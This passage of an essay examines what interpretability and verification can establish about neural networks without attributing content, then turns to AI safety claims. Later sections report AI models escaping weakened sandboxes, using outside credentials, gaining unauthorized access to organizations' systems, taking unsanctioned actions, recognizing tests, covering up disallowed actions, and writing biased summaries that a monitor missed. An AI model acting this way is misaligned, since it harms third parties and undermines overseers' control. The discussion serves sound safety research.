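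The second assumption means that each layer contains a complete record of the input. A complicated enough map can recover the value of every variable in the algorithm from this record. The third assumption means that, for any intervention, some activations make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. These networks resemble the object that gives the right outputs and keeps a record of its inputs.

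The small matching network doesn't meet the second assumption, because its hidden units take the same values for 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. This is why we could rule out one of the algorithms. But Sutter and colleagues show that, if we treat activations as exact real numbers, the assumption almost certainly holds before training for transformers, the usual type of language model. They admit that the third assumption can fail in theory, but think it usually holds in practice.

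The fifth assumption requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers, so the network's outputs still limit which algorithms fit. The theorem removes only the limits on the intermediate steps, but that is still a problem for anyone who hopes to learn how a network reaches its answers.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They measured success by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

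In an example from one of their tasks, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name. If we replace this variable with its value from a sentence in which the giver is mentioned first, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". The map succeeds in this case if the corresponding change to the network's activations makes the network answer "Kristi" too.

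The experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% for untrained, randomly initialized models of every size, even though they couldn't do the task.

On the matching task, linear maps were much less accurate in a trained network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, which were almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps were more than 80% accurate even with a randomly initialized network. For one proposed algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps weren't powerful enough in this case, because the network's activations seem to identify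 the first object.

A network can match an algorithm for a task it can't do because the map helps determine which activations the network receives during an intervention. A complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that make the remaining layers produce it. The map then does most of the computation, as we did when we labelled the candle.

As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

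This seems to be the best evidence that a trained network implements the algorithm in a way that a random one doesn't. If a simpler map is enough, more of the computation must be happening in the network rather than in the map. The evidence is not conclusive, because Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Even linear maps sometimes did better than the network itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

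### Several explanations at once

Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network that computes exclusive or, they found 85 perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs without the rest, and about 536 readings of what the neurons in each circuit do. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found 159 perfect mappings. Counting readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 would make the number of readings even higher.

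Larger networks also have more than one circuit for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This is a problem for identifying a unique set of neurons responsible for a behaviour, but not necessarily for individuating computations. Two circuits can run the same algorithm, just as two IBM computers could have the same circuit logic with different components. The many readings of a single circuit are more troubling, because they attribute different computations to the same neurons.

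Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest a way to test whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test the idea, they built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each network and scored how hard it was to tell the algorithms apart using the networks' activations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

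This comparison doesn't depend on what the activations represent. But it already relies on a restriction, because it measures how well a *linear* map can turn one network's activations into another's.

### Allowing only linear maps

Most research on the inner workings of networks allows only linear maps, and the theorem doesn't apply to these. There is good reason to prefer linear maps, since the layers of a network typically begin by taking weighted sums of earlier activations. If we can recover a variable with a weighted sum, the next layer can probably use it too.

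Some networks don't fit this assumption. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of each activation pattern indicates the symbol, and the pattern's size indicates the symbol's place in the sequence. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss this. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly, but nobody has shown that there are none.

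The restriction is non-semantic, since it concerns only activations and sums. Piccinini could accept it as a claim about which differences the network's components can respond to, and it would exclude some far-fetched mappings, much as the robust mapping account does. But it can't determine everything, because the small matching network needs no translation and we can still describe it as detecting either similarities or differences.

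### Allowing only individual neurons

A stricter rule would allow no translation and require each variable to correspond to particular neurons. Many researchers had given up on finding such a correspondence, because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in a vision model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this kind of evidence, and that we can understand most neurons directly. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks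 trained to split activations into more interpretable features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support this view by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. Across their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

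Other work suggests that explanations may become longer as models grow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of every 4,096 neurons in one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So each neuron may be easy to describe while a single prediction still involves many of them.

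Even neurons we can describe, which may be most of them, may not correspond to the variables of the algorithm we are looking for. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, maps using individual neurons were generally the least accurate on the matching task. There may also be no particular set of neurons that holds a variable. In a Goodfire demonstration, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried a similar change in smaller models, on questions where the model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they have when the question asks only about the first step.

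This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. But in 17 of the 28, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups, either of which was enough on its own. We would then have no obvious reason to say that one group holds the intermediate answer rather than the other.

The rule that variables must be neurons is non-semantic, but the main argument for it is semantic, because deciding whether a neuron has one job, or whether two concepts are unrelated, requires thinking about what they mean. The "John" neuron has one job if we describe it as adding a word, but arguably two if we describe it as identifying a person or a tool. Mace and Roskies similarly argue that scientists rely on content to find vehicles. Egan could again reply that content might guide us to the right neurons without being part of what makes them vehicles.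 In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units, which seems more sensible than ruling out everything except neurons in advance.

### Testing mappings on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose we think a child matches pairs of shapes and faces by following the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell up from down, we would expect the child to match pairs of arrows just as well. If the child fails, we should doubt that the algorithm was a good description of what the child had learned.

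This test can expose some of the most far-fetched maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. But the untrained language models reached 100% accuracy on sentences held out from the map's training data, so new sentences don't always make the test hard enough.

The small matching network also has a limit. It wrongly answers no whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero. For example, given the numbers 200, 0, 1 and 0, it should answer yes, since both pairs contain different numbers. But *a* is 200 and *b* is 1, so *y* is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network answers no.

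We could write a longer algorithm that included this exception. It would predict the network's answers perfectly, and judged against it, the network would never make a mistake, just as the broken adder correctly computed a faulty rule. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if simple algorithms generally predict more, or if a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them.

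The blog post *how far can observation take us* finds that several circuits can match a model's outputs even on inputs far from its training data, so predicting outputs is not enough to show that the model implements a given algorithm. We also have to predict the effects of interventions.

We can check whether a prediction comes true without saying what anything represents, but content often matters earlier, when we choose the new inputs. In one study that Geiger and colleagues cite, researchers asked a model whether a price lay between two numbers, and tested whether it treated Canadian dollars and Turkish lira the same way. We could list the test sentences and correct answers as strings of characters, but we would have no reason to group those strings if we didn't know they were about money.

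### Would content do better?

Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla each argue that content helps to determine what a system computes or implements. Geiger and colleagues mention this as a possible way to narrow down the mappings, but it is hard to combine with the rest of their account. They assume that a network's inputs and outputs already have content, and suggest that its internal states get their content largely from their causal role in the algorithm the network implements. We would then have to know which algorithm that is before we could say what the internal states represent. If we allowed every mapping, the same states would represent far too many things.

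To avoid the circle, content has to come from somewhere else. A state could represent whatever it reliably varies with, but this wouldn't exclude the untrained language models, because their activations differ from one sentence to the next and so vary with who gives the mango to whom. A theory based on teleological functions would exclude them, since nothing has yet selected their states for the task. It helps less with trained models. Training mostly rewards a language model for its outputs, so two algorithms that always gave the same outputs would earn the same reward. It is hard to see how this could give the internal states the function of carrying out one algorithm rather than the other.

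Content doesn't help with relabelling in the small matching network either, any more than it did with Shagrir's two robot arms.

Better interventions can provide some of what we might want from content. In another of his experiments, Yavuz asked a small language model to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to 0 had almost no effect. But hardly anything changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had for other countries. The model needs a fairly constant signal from these neurons, and there is no sign that the signal carries information about the particular question. The first result alone might have suggested that it carried information about the right capital. Yavuz could find this out without a theory of what neurons represent,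 though he did have to know that the other questions were also about capitals.

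## Safety claims that attribute no content to a network

Some claims about a network are true or false whatever algorithm we say it implements. The two kinds of indeterminacy suggest a test for recognizing these claims. We first relabel the network's internal states, giving them different values or meanings, and then regroup the states. If neither change could affect whether a claim is true, we can check the claim without knowing what the internal states represent. This test isn't part of anyone's theory of computation, but Shagrir, Egan and Piccinini could all accept its results.

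The engineer described above found a unit that is highly active only when two earlier units are. The engineer could report this in several ways.

| Claim | Could relabelling change its truth value? | Could regrouping? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit detects requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. | yes | yes |
| The unit computes AND. | yes | yes |
| The unit is on only when both earlier units are on. | no | yes, by moving the point at which a unit counts as on |
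| The unit's activation exceeds 0.5 only when both earlier activations exceed 0.5. | no | no |

The last claim is about the inside of the network, but it attributes no content because it mentions only measured quantities. Someone who prefers a threshold of 0.6 can make a different claim, but that wouldn't show that the engineer's claim was false.

We have to consider every relabelling, because a claim can stay true under one of them by chance. A full adder still adds if we swap 0 and 1 on every wire, but not if we swap them on only one input wire.

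### Bounds on outputs

A safety claim most clearly attributes no content to a network when it doesn't mention the network's internal states. One example is the claim that a network's output never exceeds a given number for any input in a given set. Formal verification aims to prove such claims for the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

For example, suppose each of the small matching network's four inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we want to know how large its output *y* can get. We can't try every input, but we can follow the range of possible values through the layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer must be between 0 and 1. The sums *a* and *b* are then between 0 and 2, so neither *a* − *b* nor *b* − *a* can exceed 2. The output unit adds these two and subtracts something that might be 0, so *y* is at most 4.

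This proof is valid, but the bound is poor because it treats the units as if they were independent. In fact *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive, so *a* is at most 1, and so is *b*. Similarly, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* can't both be positive. If *a* is the larger, the value before the final ReLU is

(*a* − *b*) − 0.99(*a* + *b*) = 0.01*a* − 1.99*b*,

which is at most 0.01. The same is true with *a* and *b* exchanged, so *y* never exceeds 0.01. We needed to know how the units are connected to prove this, but not whether they detect matches or differences.

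Researchers have begun to apply such methods to transformers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow a whole set of slightly altered inputs through a transformer's blocks at once. They describe the set with equations that keep some of the relationships between values that simple ranges lose, such as that attention weights (which control how much the model draws on each position in the text) add up to 1. They can then certify, for example, that the positions with the most attention stay the same for every input in the set. This claim also passes the test, because it doesn't depend on what the words in those positions mean.

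*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated set. It does this with a solver, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. The method isn't meant for arbitrary language models. When attempts to discover suitable circuits failed, the researchers built ones they could verify.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

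In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how often a network gets the right answer. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and, going by the dimensions in the paper, 8,320 parameters.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks produce their outputs. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the inputs are 12, 50, 7 and 30, almost all the weight goes to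 50.

Because the head takes a weighted average, we don't have to check every combination. Consider the simpler sequences made from 12, 50, 7 and 30 using at most three different numbers, with 50 still the largest and 30 still last. Roughly speaking, if the network is right about all of these, it must be right about the original sequence. By checking only sequences of this kind, Gross and colleagues proved that the network's average accuracy is at least 95.31%. This took about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, about four million times fewer than checking every input would take.

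Some even shorter proofs replaced more of the network with a simplified description and assumed the worst case for whatever the description left out. One took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy. The networks were just as accurate as before, but the proof ruled out fewer errors.

A mistaken explanation of the network wouldn't make such a guarantee false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound. If the explanation fits the network poorly, the bound is lower. The idea that the head gives more weight to larger numbers can therefore help us find a proof without being part of what we prove, much as Egan thinks content can help scientists find a vehicle.

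The main obstacle to larger networks is that errors build up. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them. Each approximation was close, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. The bound of 4 on the matching network is too high for a similar reason.

There have been several attempts to extend this work. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to each block that researchers extract from a transformer, and combines these into a certificate for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. It relies on a crosscoder, a second network that researchers train to describe the activations in many layers with a single list of features. If the description is off by at most ε in one layer,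 the next layer can magnify differences by at most *K*, and the description of that layer adds an error of at most δ, then

error in the next layer ≤ *K*ε + δ.

Suppose *K* is 2 and δ is 0.1 in every layer. If the initial error is zero, the limit on the error rises to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers.

The experiments used a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the networks that pick the largest number. The researchers obtained useful bounds within single MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, but none for the whole model. The difficulty was the size of the errors rather than computing time, since training each crosscoder took less than three hours on one GPU.

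### Counting what an agent does

Nobody has a proof of this kind for the models that companies sell as agents. Developers instead run these models many times and count what the models do. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help the model finish.

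杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 kinds of flawed sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

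These rates pass the test because the logs would contain the same commands whether we took some internal state of the model to represent a password, an obstacle or nothing at all.

But there is also more than one way to group the model's *actions*. Anthropic distinguishes three things that a model might do, and the rates differ greatly. (Pogorelec's figures predate O'Rahilly and Kaviani's article by two weeks, but appear to match the middle row.)

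| What the testers count | What they need to know | Reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox, or trying to | where the boundary is and where each command was directed | 21–32% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models |
| Using what is there | which files and credentials came from outside, and whether the model used them | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 39% for Mythos 5 |
| Using it without reasonable authorization | what the instructions allowed | 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, 25.8% for Mythos 5 |

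The figures in the bottom row also appear in Loupia (2026), *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

A model that looks outside and then uses nothing is rather like a medium voltage in the three-voltage circuit. We can group this case with staying inside or with escaping. Depending on which we choose, the same logs make recent models look very reliable or fairly unreliable. Both rates are correct, so anyone who quotes one should say which grouping it is based on.

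The rows also differ in how much interpretation they need. A program could detect an attempt to leave by checking the address in a command, without assuming anything about the model's goals. But someone has to understand the instructions to decide whether the model had reasonable authorization.

### Removing a direction

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If *u* is an arrow of length 1 in this space, we remove its direction from an activation *h* by replacing *h* with

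*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

where *h* · *u* measures how far *h* extends along *u*. Suppose that after we do this in a certain layer, a model answers a question that it had refused to answer. One researcher might call *u* the direction for refusal, and another might call it the direction for danger. The result is the same either way. It is even the same if we reverse the arrow, because the two minus signs cancel.

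Regrouping is more of a problem, because it can change the result of removing a direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. Removing the direction of the first neuron leaves *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. But we could first translate the activations into *p* = *x* + *y* and *q* = *y*, a reversible translation of the sort that Geiger and colleagues allow, which gives *p* = 4 and *q* = 1. Increasing *x* alone increases *p* alone, so the direction to remove is now that of *p*. Setting *p* to 0 and translating back gives *x* = −1 and *y* = 1. We have removed "the same direction" in both cases, but the next layer receives different activations and may respond differently.

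The causal claim therefore passes only if it specifies exactly what the researcher did to the activations. For example, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* examines whether each connection in a circuit is necessary "under a specified ablation semantics", meaning a stated rule for removing parts of the network.

The crosscoder experiments show why the choice of grouping matters. The researchers removed the feature that contributed most to each neuron in one layer. They then scored how well the model predicted text, on a scale from 0 (as badly as with every feature removed) to 1 (as well as the original model). In a crosscoder trained to concentrate each neuron's activity in one feature, removing the largest feature lowered the score by 0.38, while removing the second-largest lowered it by only 0.01. In an ordinary crosscoder for the same model, removing the largest feature lowered the score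 only about three times as much as removing the second-largest.

The claim that removing these numbers has this effect is true for each crosscoder separately, and we don't need to know what any feature stands for to make it. But the claim that a single feature accounts for nearly all of the effect at each neuron depends on which crosscoder we use to divide up the activity.

### Where content comes back

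The proofs about picking the largest number don't specify what the networks' internal states represent, but they do assume that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers. If we reverse the order, so that the symbol for 0 stands for 63, the symbol for 1 stands for 62 and so on, the same networks pick the *smallest* number, and the 95.31% guarantee still holds, but for that task instead. The AND/OR gate is the same case with two symbols instead of 64, because AND gives the smaller of two binary digits and OR gives the larger.

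We could avoid this by describing the task as picking whichever symbol comes last in a fixed list. That description would be accurate, but it would leave out why anyone would want a network to do the task.

Content in the description of a task is different from content in the network. A guarantee that a thermostat will keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees mentions temperature but doesn't imply that anything in the thermostat represents temperature. The content belongs to the specification of what the device should do. Shagrir could reply that a network's inputs and outputs also have content, if only because users assign it. That may be true, but it leaves open what the states between inputs and outputs represent.

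A specification that uses the word "harmful" is harder to check than one about the largest number. Gross and colleagues' method works with any performance measure that we can specify formally, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. Developers can instead claim that a classifier scores fewer than one in a thousand of a model's outputs above 0.5. This claim passes the test, but it is informative about harm only if the classifier is good at recognizing harm. The word "false" is also hard to specify, because "it is raining" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. No list of forbidden sentences could capture that difference, so the specification has to mention the world as well as the output.

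What an agent has done can also depend on its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If the systems had been simulated, the same commands would have been part of the exercise.

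Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which a program can recognize by their form alone, as Fodor's formality condition requires. In the second stage, Claude reviewed these to judge what had happened and found no further cases as serious as the four.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 are another example of content in the specification. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the evaluation's intended scope, in 9 of 43 runs. To count these runs, we have to know what the model did and what the institute intended, but not what the model's internal states represented.

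Another assumption is that the test inputs resemble those a model will receive in use. Anthropic chose tempting scenarios for its sandbox test and, as 杨 notes, warns that the rates are not the probabilities of an escape in real use. It also isn't obvious what counts as resemblance. We would probably say that a test resembles a real job if the instructions mean the same thing and as much is at stake. But the model may respond to differences that we ignore, such as a style of wording common in tests.

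Anthropic tries to measure something like this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Mythos 5.2 was scored as aware of being tested in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A transcript counts if the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and this affects one of its choices. Saying that a transcript counts is therefore a claim about what the model's internal states represent, so relabelling those states could make the claim false.

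cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. One could investigate without interpreting the internal states, by comparing how often the model does something in tests and in ordinary use. This wouldn't show *why* the rates differed, and for rare acts it would require a great deal of data, but it would show whether the tests were a good guide.

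### The same behaviour from different internals

A more general objection is that two networks can pass the same tests for different reasons, and may then behave differently on new inputs. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety therefore requires knowing how a system's parts work together, since there are usually too many possible inputs to test. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. They say ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this error, but it was easy to explain once researchers had found neurons that responded to both images and text.

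Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behaviour-based safety measures are unreliable against some sophisticated failures, such as when a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

This objection doesn't affect a proved bound, which covers every input in its set whatever the network's internals. But the proof may not work for another network. Networks with the same training and similar performance can have quite different weights, so Gross and colleagues ran their proofs on each of the 151 networks separately.

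A measured rate depends much more on which inputs we test. If we tested the small matching network only on 0s and 1s, it would get a perfect score, and we wouldn't discover that it gets the input (200, 0, 1, 0) wrong.

Causal claims have a different weakness. Yavuz found cases in which either of two separate groups of neurons was enough to change a model's answer. Similarly, a model may have another way to produce an output after we remove one direction, so "removing this direction changed this output" doesn't establish that "the model can't produce this output without this direction." Establishing the second claim would take something like formal verification, because we would have to consider every input, including any that an attacker might design to get around the change.

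I think the objection shows that we need to look inside networks, but not that we always need to say what their states represent. We can describe differences in weights, connections and the effects of interventions without attributing content. Attributing content is more useful for deciding what to investigate. A researcher could list the images that activate one of CLIP's neurons without making any claim about content, but to think of testing CLIP on an apple with a label stuck to it, they would have to notice that some of the images showed an object and others showed its name.

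Some differences between networks are hard even to state without attributing content to them. Suppose two models never leave the sandbox during tests, one because it follows its instructions wherever it is, and the other because it recognizes the test. Their weights must differ somehow, but we would have to say what it means for a network to recognize a test before we could say which differences make a model one kind rather than the other.

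## Safety claims about deception, belief and knowledge

When we say that a network recognizes a test, we are saying what it takes its situation to be. Claims about deception also depend on what the network takes to be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The false belief belongs to the person being misled, so we could mention it in the specification of what the system did, as we can with "harmful". But the attempt is the system's, and a system that is trying to make someone believe something false must take it to be false, or at least not take it to be true.

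Suppose a coding agent reports that a program works when it has a serious bug. The agent may have misread the results of its checks, picked up a habit of reporting success because training rewarded it, or wanted a reviewer to accept work that the reviewer would otherwise reject. Only the last case is strategic deception, but the report could be the same in all three. The report looks like a lie if some internal state of the agent stands for "the program has a bug", but it looks like an honest mistake if we relabel that state to stand for "the program works". Relabelling can therefore change whether a claim of deception is true, so we can't check the claim without saying what the agent's states represent.

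*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses a weaker definition that avoids this, on which a model deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers where users will predictably misunderstand them, whatever happens inside it. We could check for this kind of deception by studying the answers and the users. That is enough for some problems. Smith and colleagues, for example, think developers can measure and reduce a chatbot's flattery from its behaviour alone. But a model that was trying to fool its testers might behave well whenever they were watching. Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of catching such a model by looking inside it depends on the richer definition.

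### Why the examples are missing

Testing a deception detector requires cases where we already know whether a model is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that we don't have enough of these cases.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have learned to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues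 think the second is more likely, because the training was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

We could test for deception by changing what the model has reason to think about its audience. A poker player who learns that the opponent can see the cards has no reason to bluff. We could tell the loan model that nobody monitors the summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality. But this test works only if the model believes what we tell it.

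Role-play makes that hard to establish. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, since a novelist whose character lies to the President isn't lying to the reader. When they asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt was most likely to have, it often guessed AI safety researcher. It rarely guessed this for prompts from real users. (They acknowledge that a model may not think about how realistic a prompt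 is until someone asks.)

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and Gemini then identified itself as Qwen. It was very difficult to talk Gemini out of this, whereas models given MASK's characters almost always dropped them when told they could stop role-playing. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its answer was false but honest, although we might record it as a lie because the model normally calls itself Gemini.

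It is easier to tell what an animal believes because we usually know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know that there is food inside. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In a pure conversation, its statements are its only actions, so if two of them conflict, it may have done nothing else that could show which one it believes. Agents provide better evidence because they also act outside the conversation. For example, an agent might say that it has deleted a file and then open that file.

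### Looking for lies instead

Some researchers try to detect lies rather than deception. Williams and colleagues define a lie in the standard way, as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. Under this definition, we don't need to know what the speaker hoped to achieve to identify a lie.

This would miss some deception, because the coding agent could mislead the reviewer by truthfully listing the checks that passed and leaving out the rest. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and looking for lies in the answers, which might help. Their main concern is that we would still have to know what the model believes. Suppose we train a model to answer incorrectly whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. It might know that its answers are wrong, or it might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Role-play is also still a problem, because if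 everything a model writes in character counts as knowingly false, then the model is lying even when the character tells the truth. And Gemini may not have been lying when it falsely called itself Qwen.

The word "knowingly" adds a further condition because, as Fodor noted, nobody can know something false. The claim that the coding agent *knew* about the bug is true only if the program has the bug, so we can't confirm it by examining the agent alone.

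Another idea is to label examples using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, we can confidently label the example as deceptive. But a detector that does well on such examples may only be detecting text about deception. In 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. That is less reassuring now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

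We could also give a model a belief by training it on invented documents, and then train it to lie about that belief. But training on the documents doesn't always produce the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Once we have trained the model to lie, we can't check whether it has the belief just by asking.

Real incidents may be more useful. Lindsey mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These cases involve actions as well as words, but we would still have to find out whether each cover-up was a strategy or a habit.

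### A probe for false statements

The most common proposal for detecting deception from the inside is a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a standard kind. If *x* is the list of activations at some point in the network, the probe calculates

P(true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

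Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose *x* has only two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is 0. For activations of (2, 1), the sum is 3 and the probe gives 95% for "true". For (0, 2), the sum is −2 and the probe gives 12%. If we reverse the signs of *w* and *b*, the results become 5% and 88%, and we have a probe for "false". The activations are the same for both probes, and the researcher's labels determine which end of the scale means "true".

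They also determine what the probe is about. In that study, the label was the answer that the model's instructions called for. If the instructions are to deceive, that answer can differ from the correct one, so a probe that predicts the label well may detect what the model is about to say rather than what it believes.

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that activations *represent* a property, such as a statement being false. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes these conditions, and we could apply them to a probe as follows.

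| Condition | What to test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the probe separate true from false statements that are new to it? | It may rely on something else that differs between them, such as the wording. |
| Use | If we change the activations along the probe's direction, does the model treat the statement differently? | The change may affect other things too. |
| Misrepresentation | Are there false statements that the activations mark as true, and that the model also acts on as if they were true? | The fault may be in the probe. |

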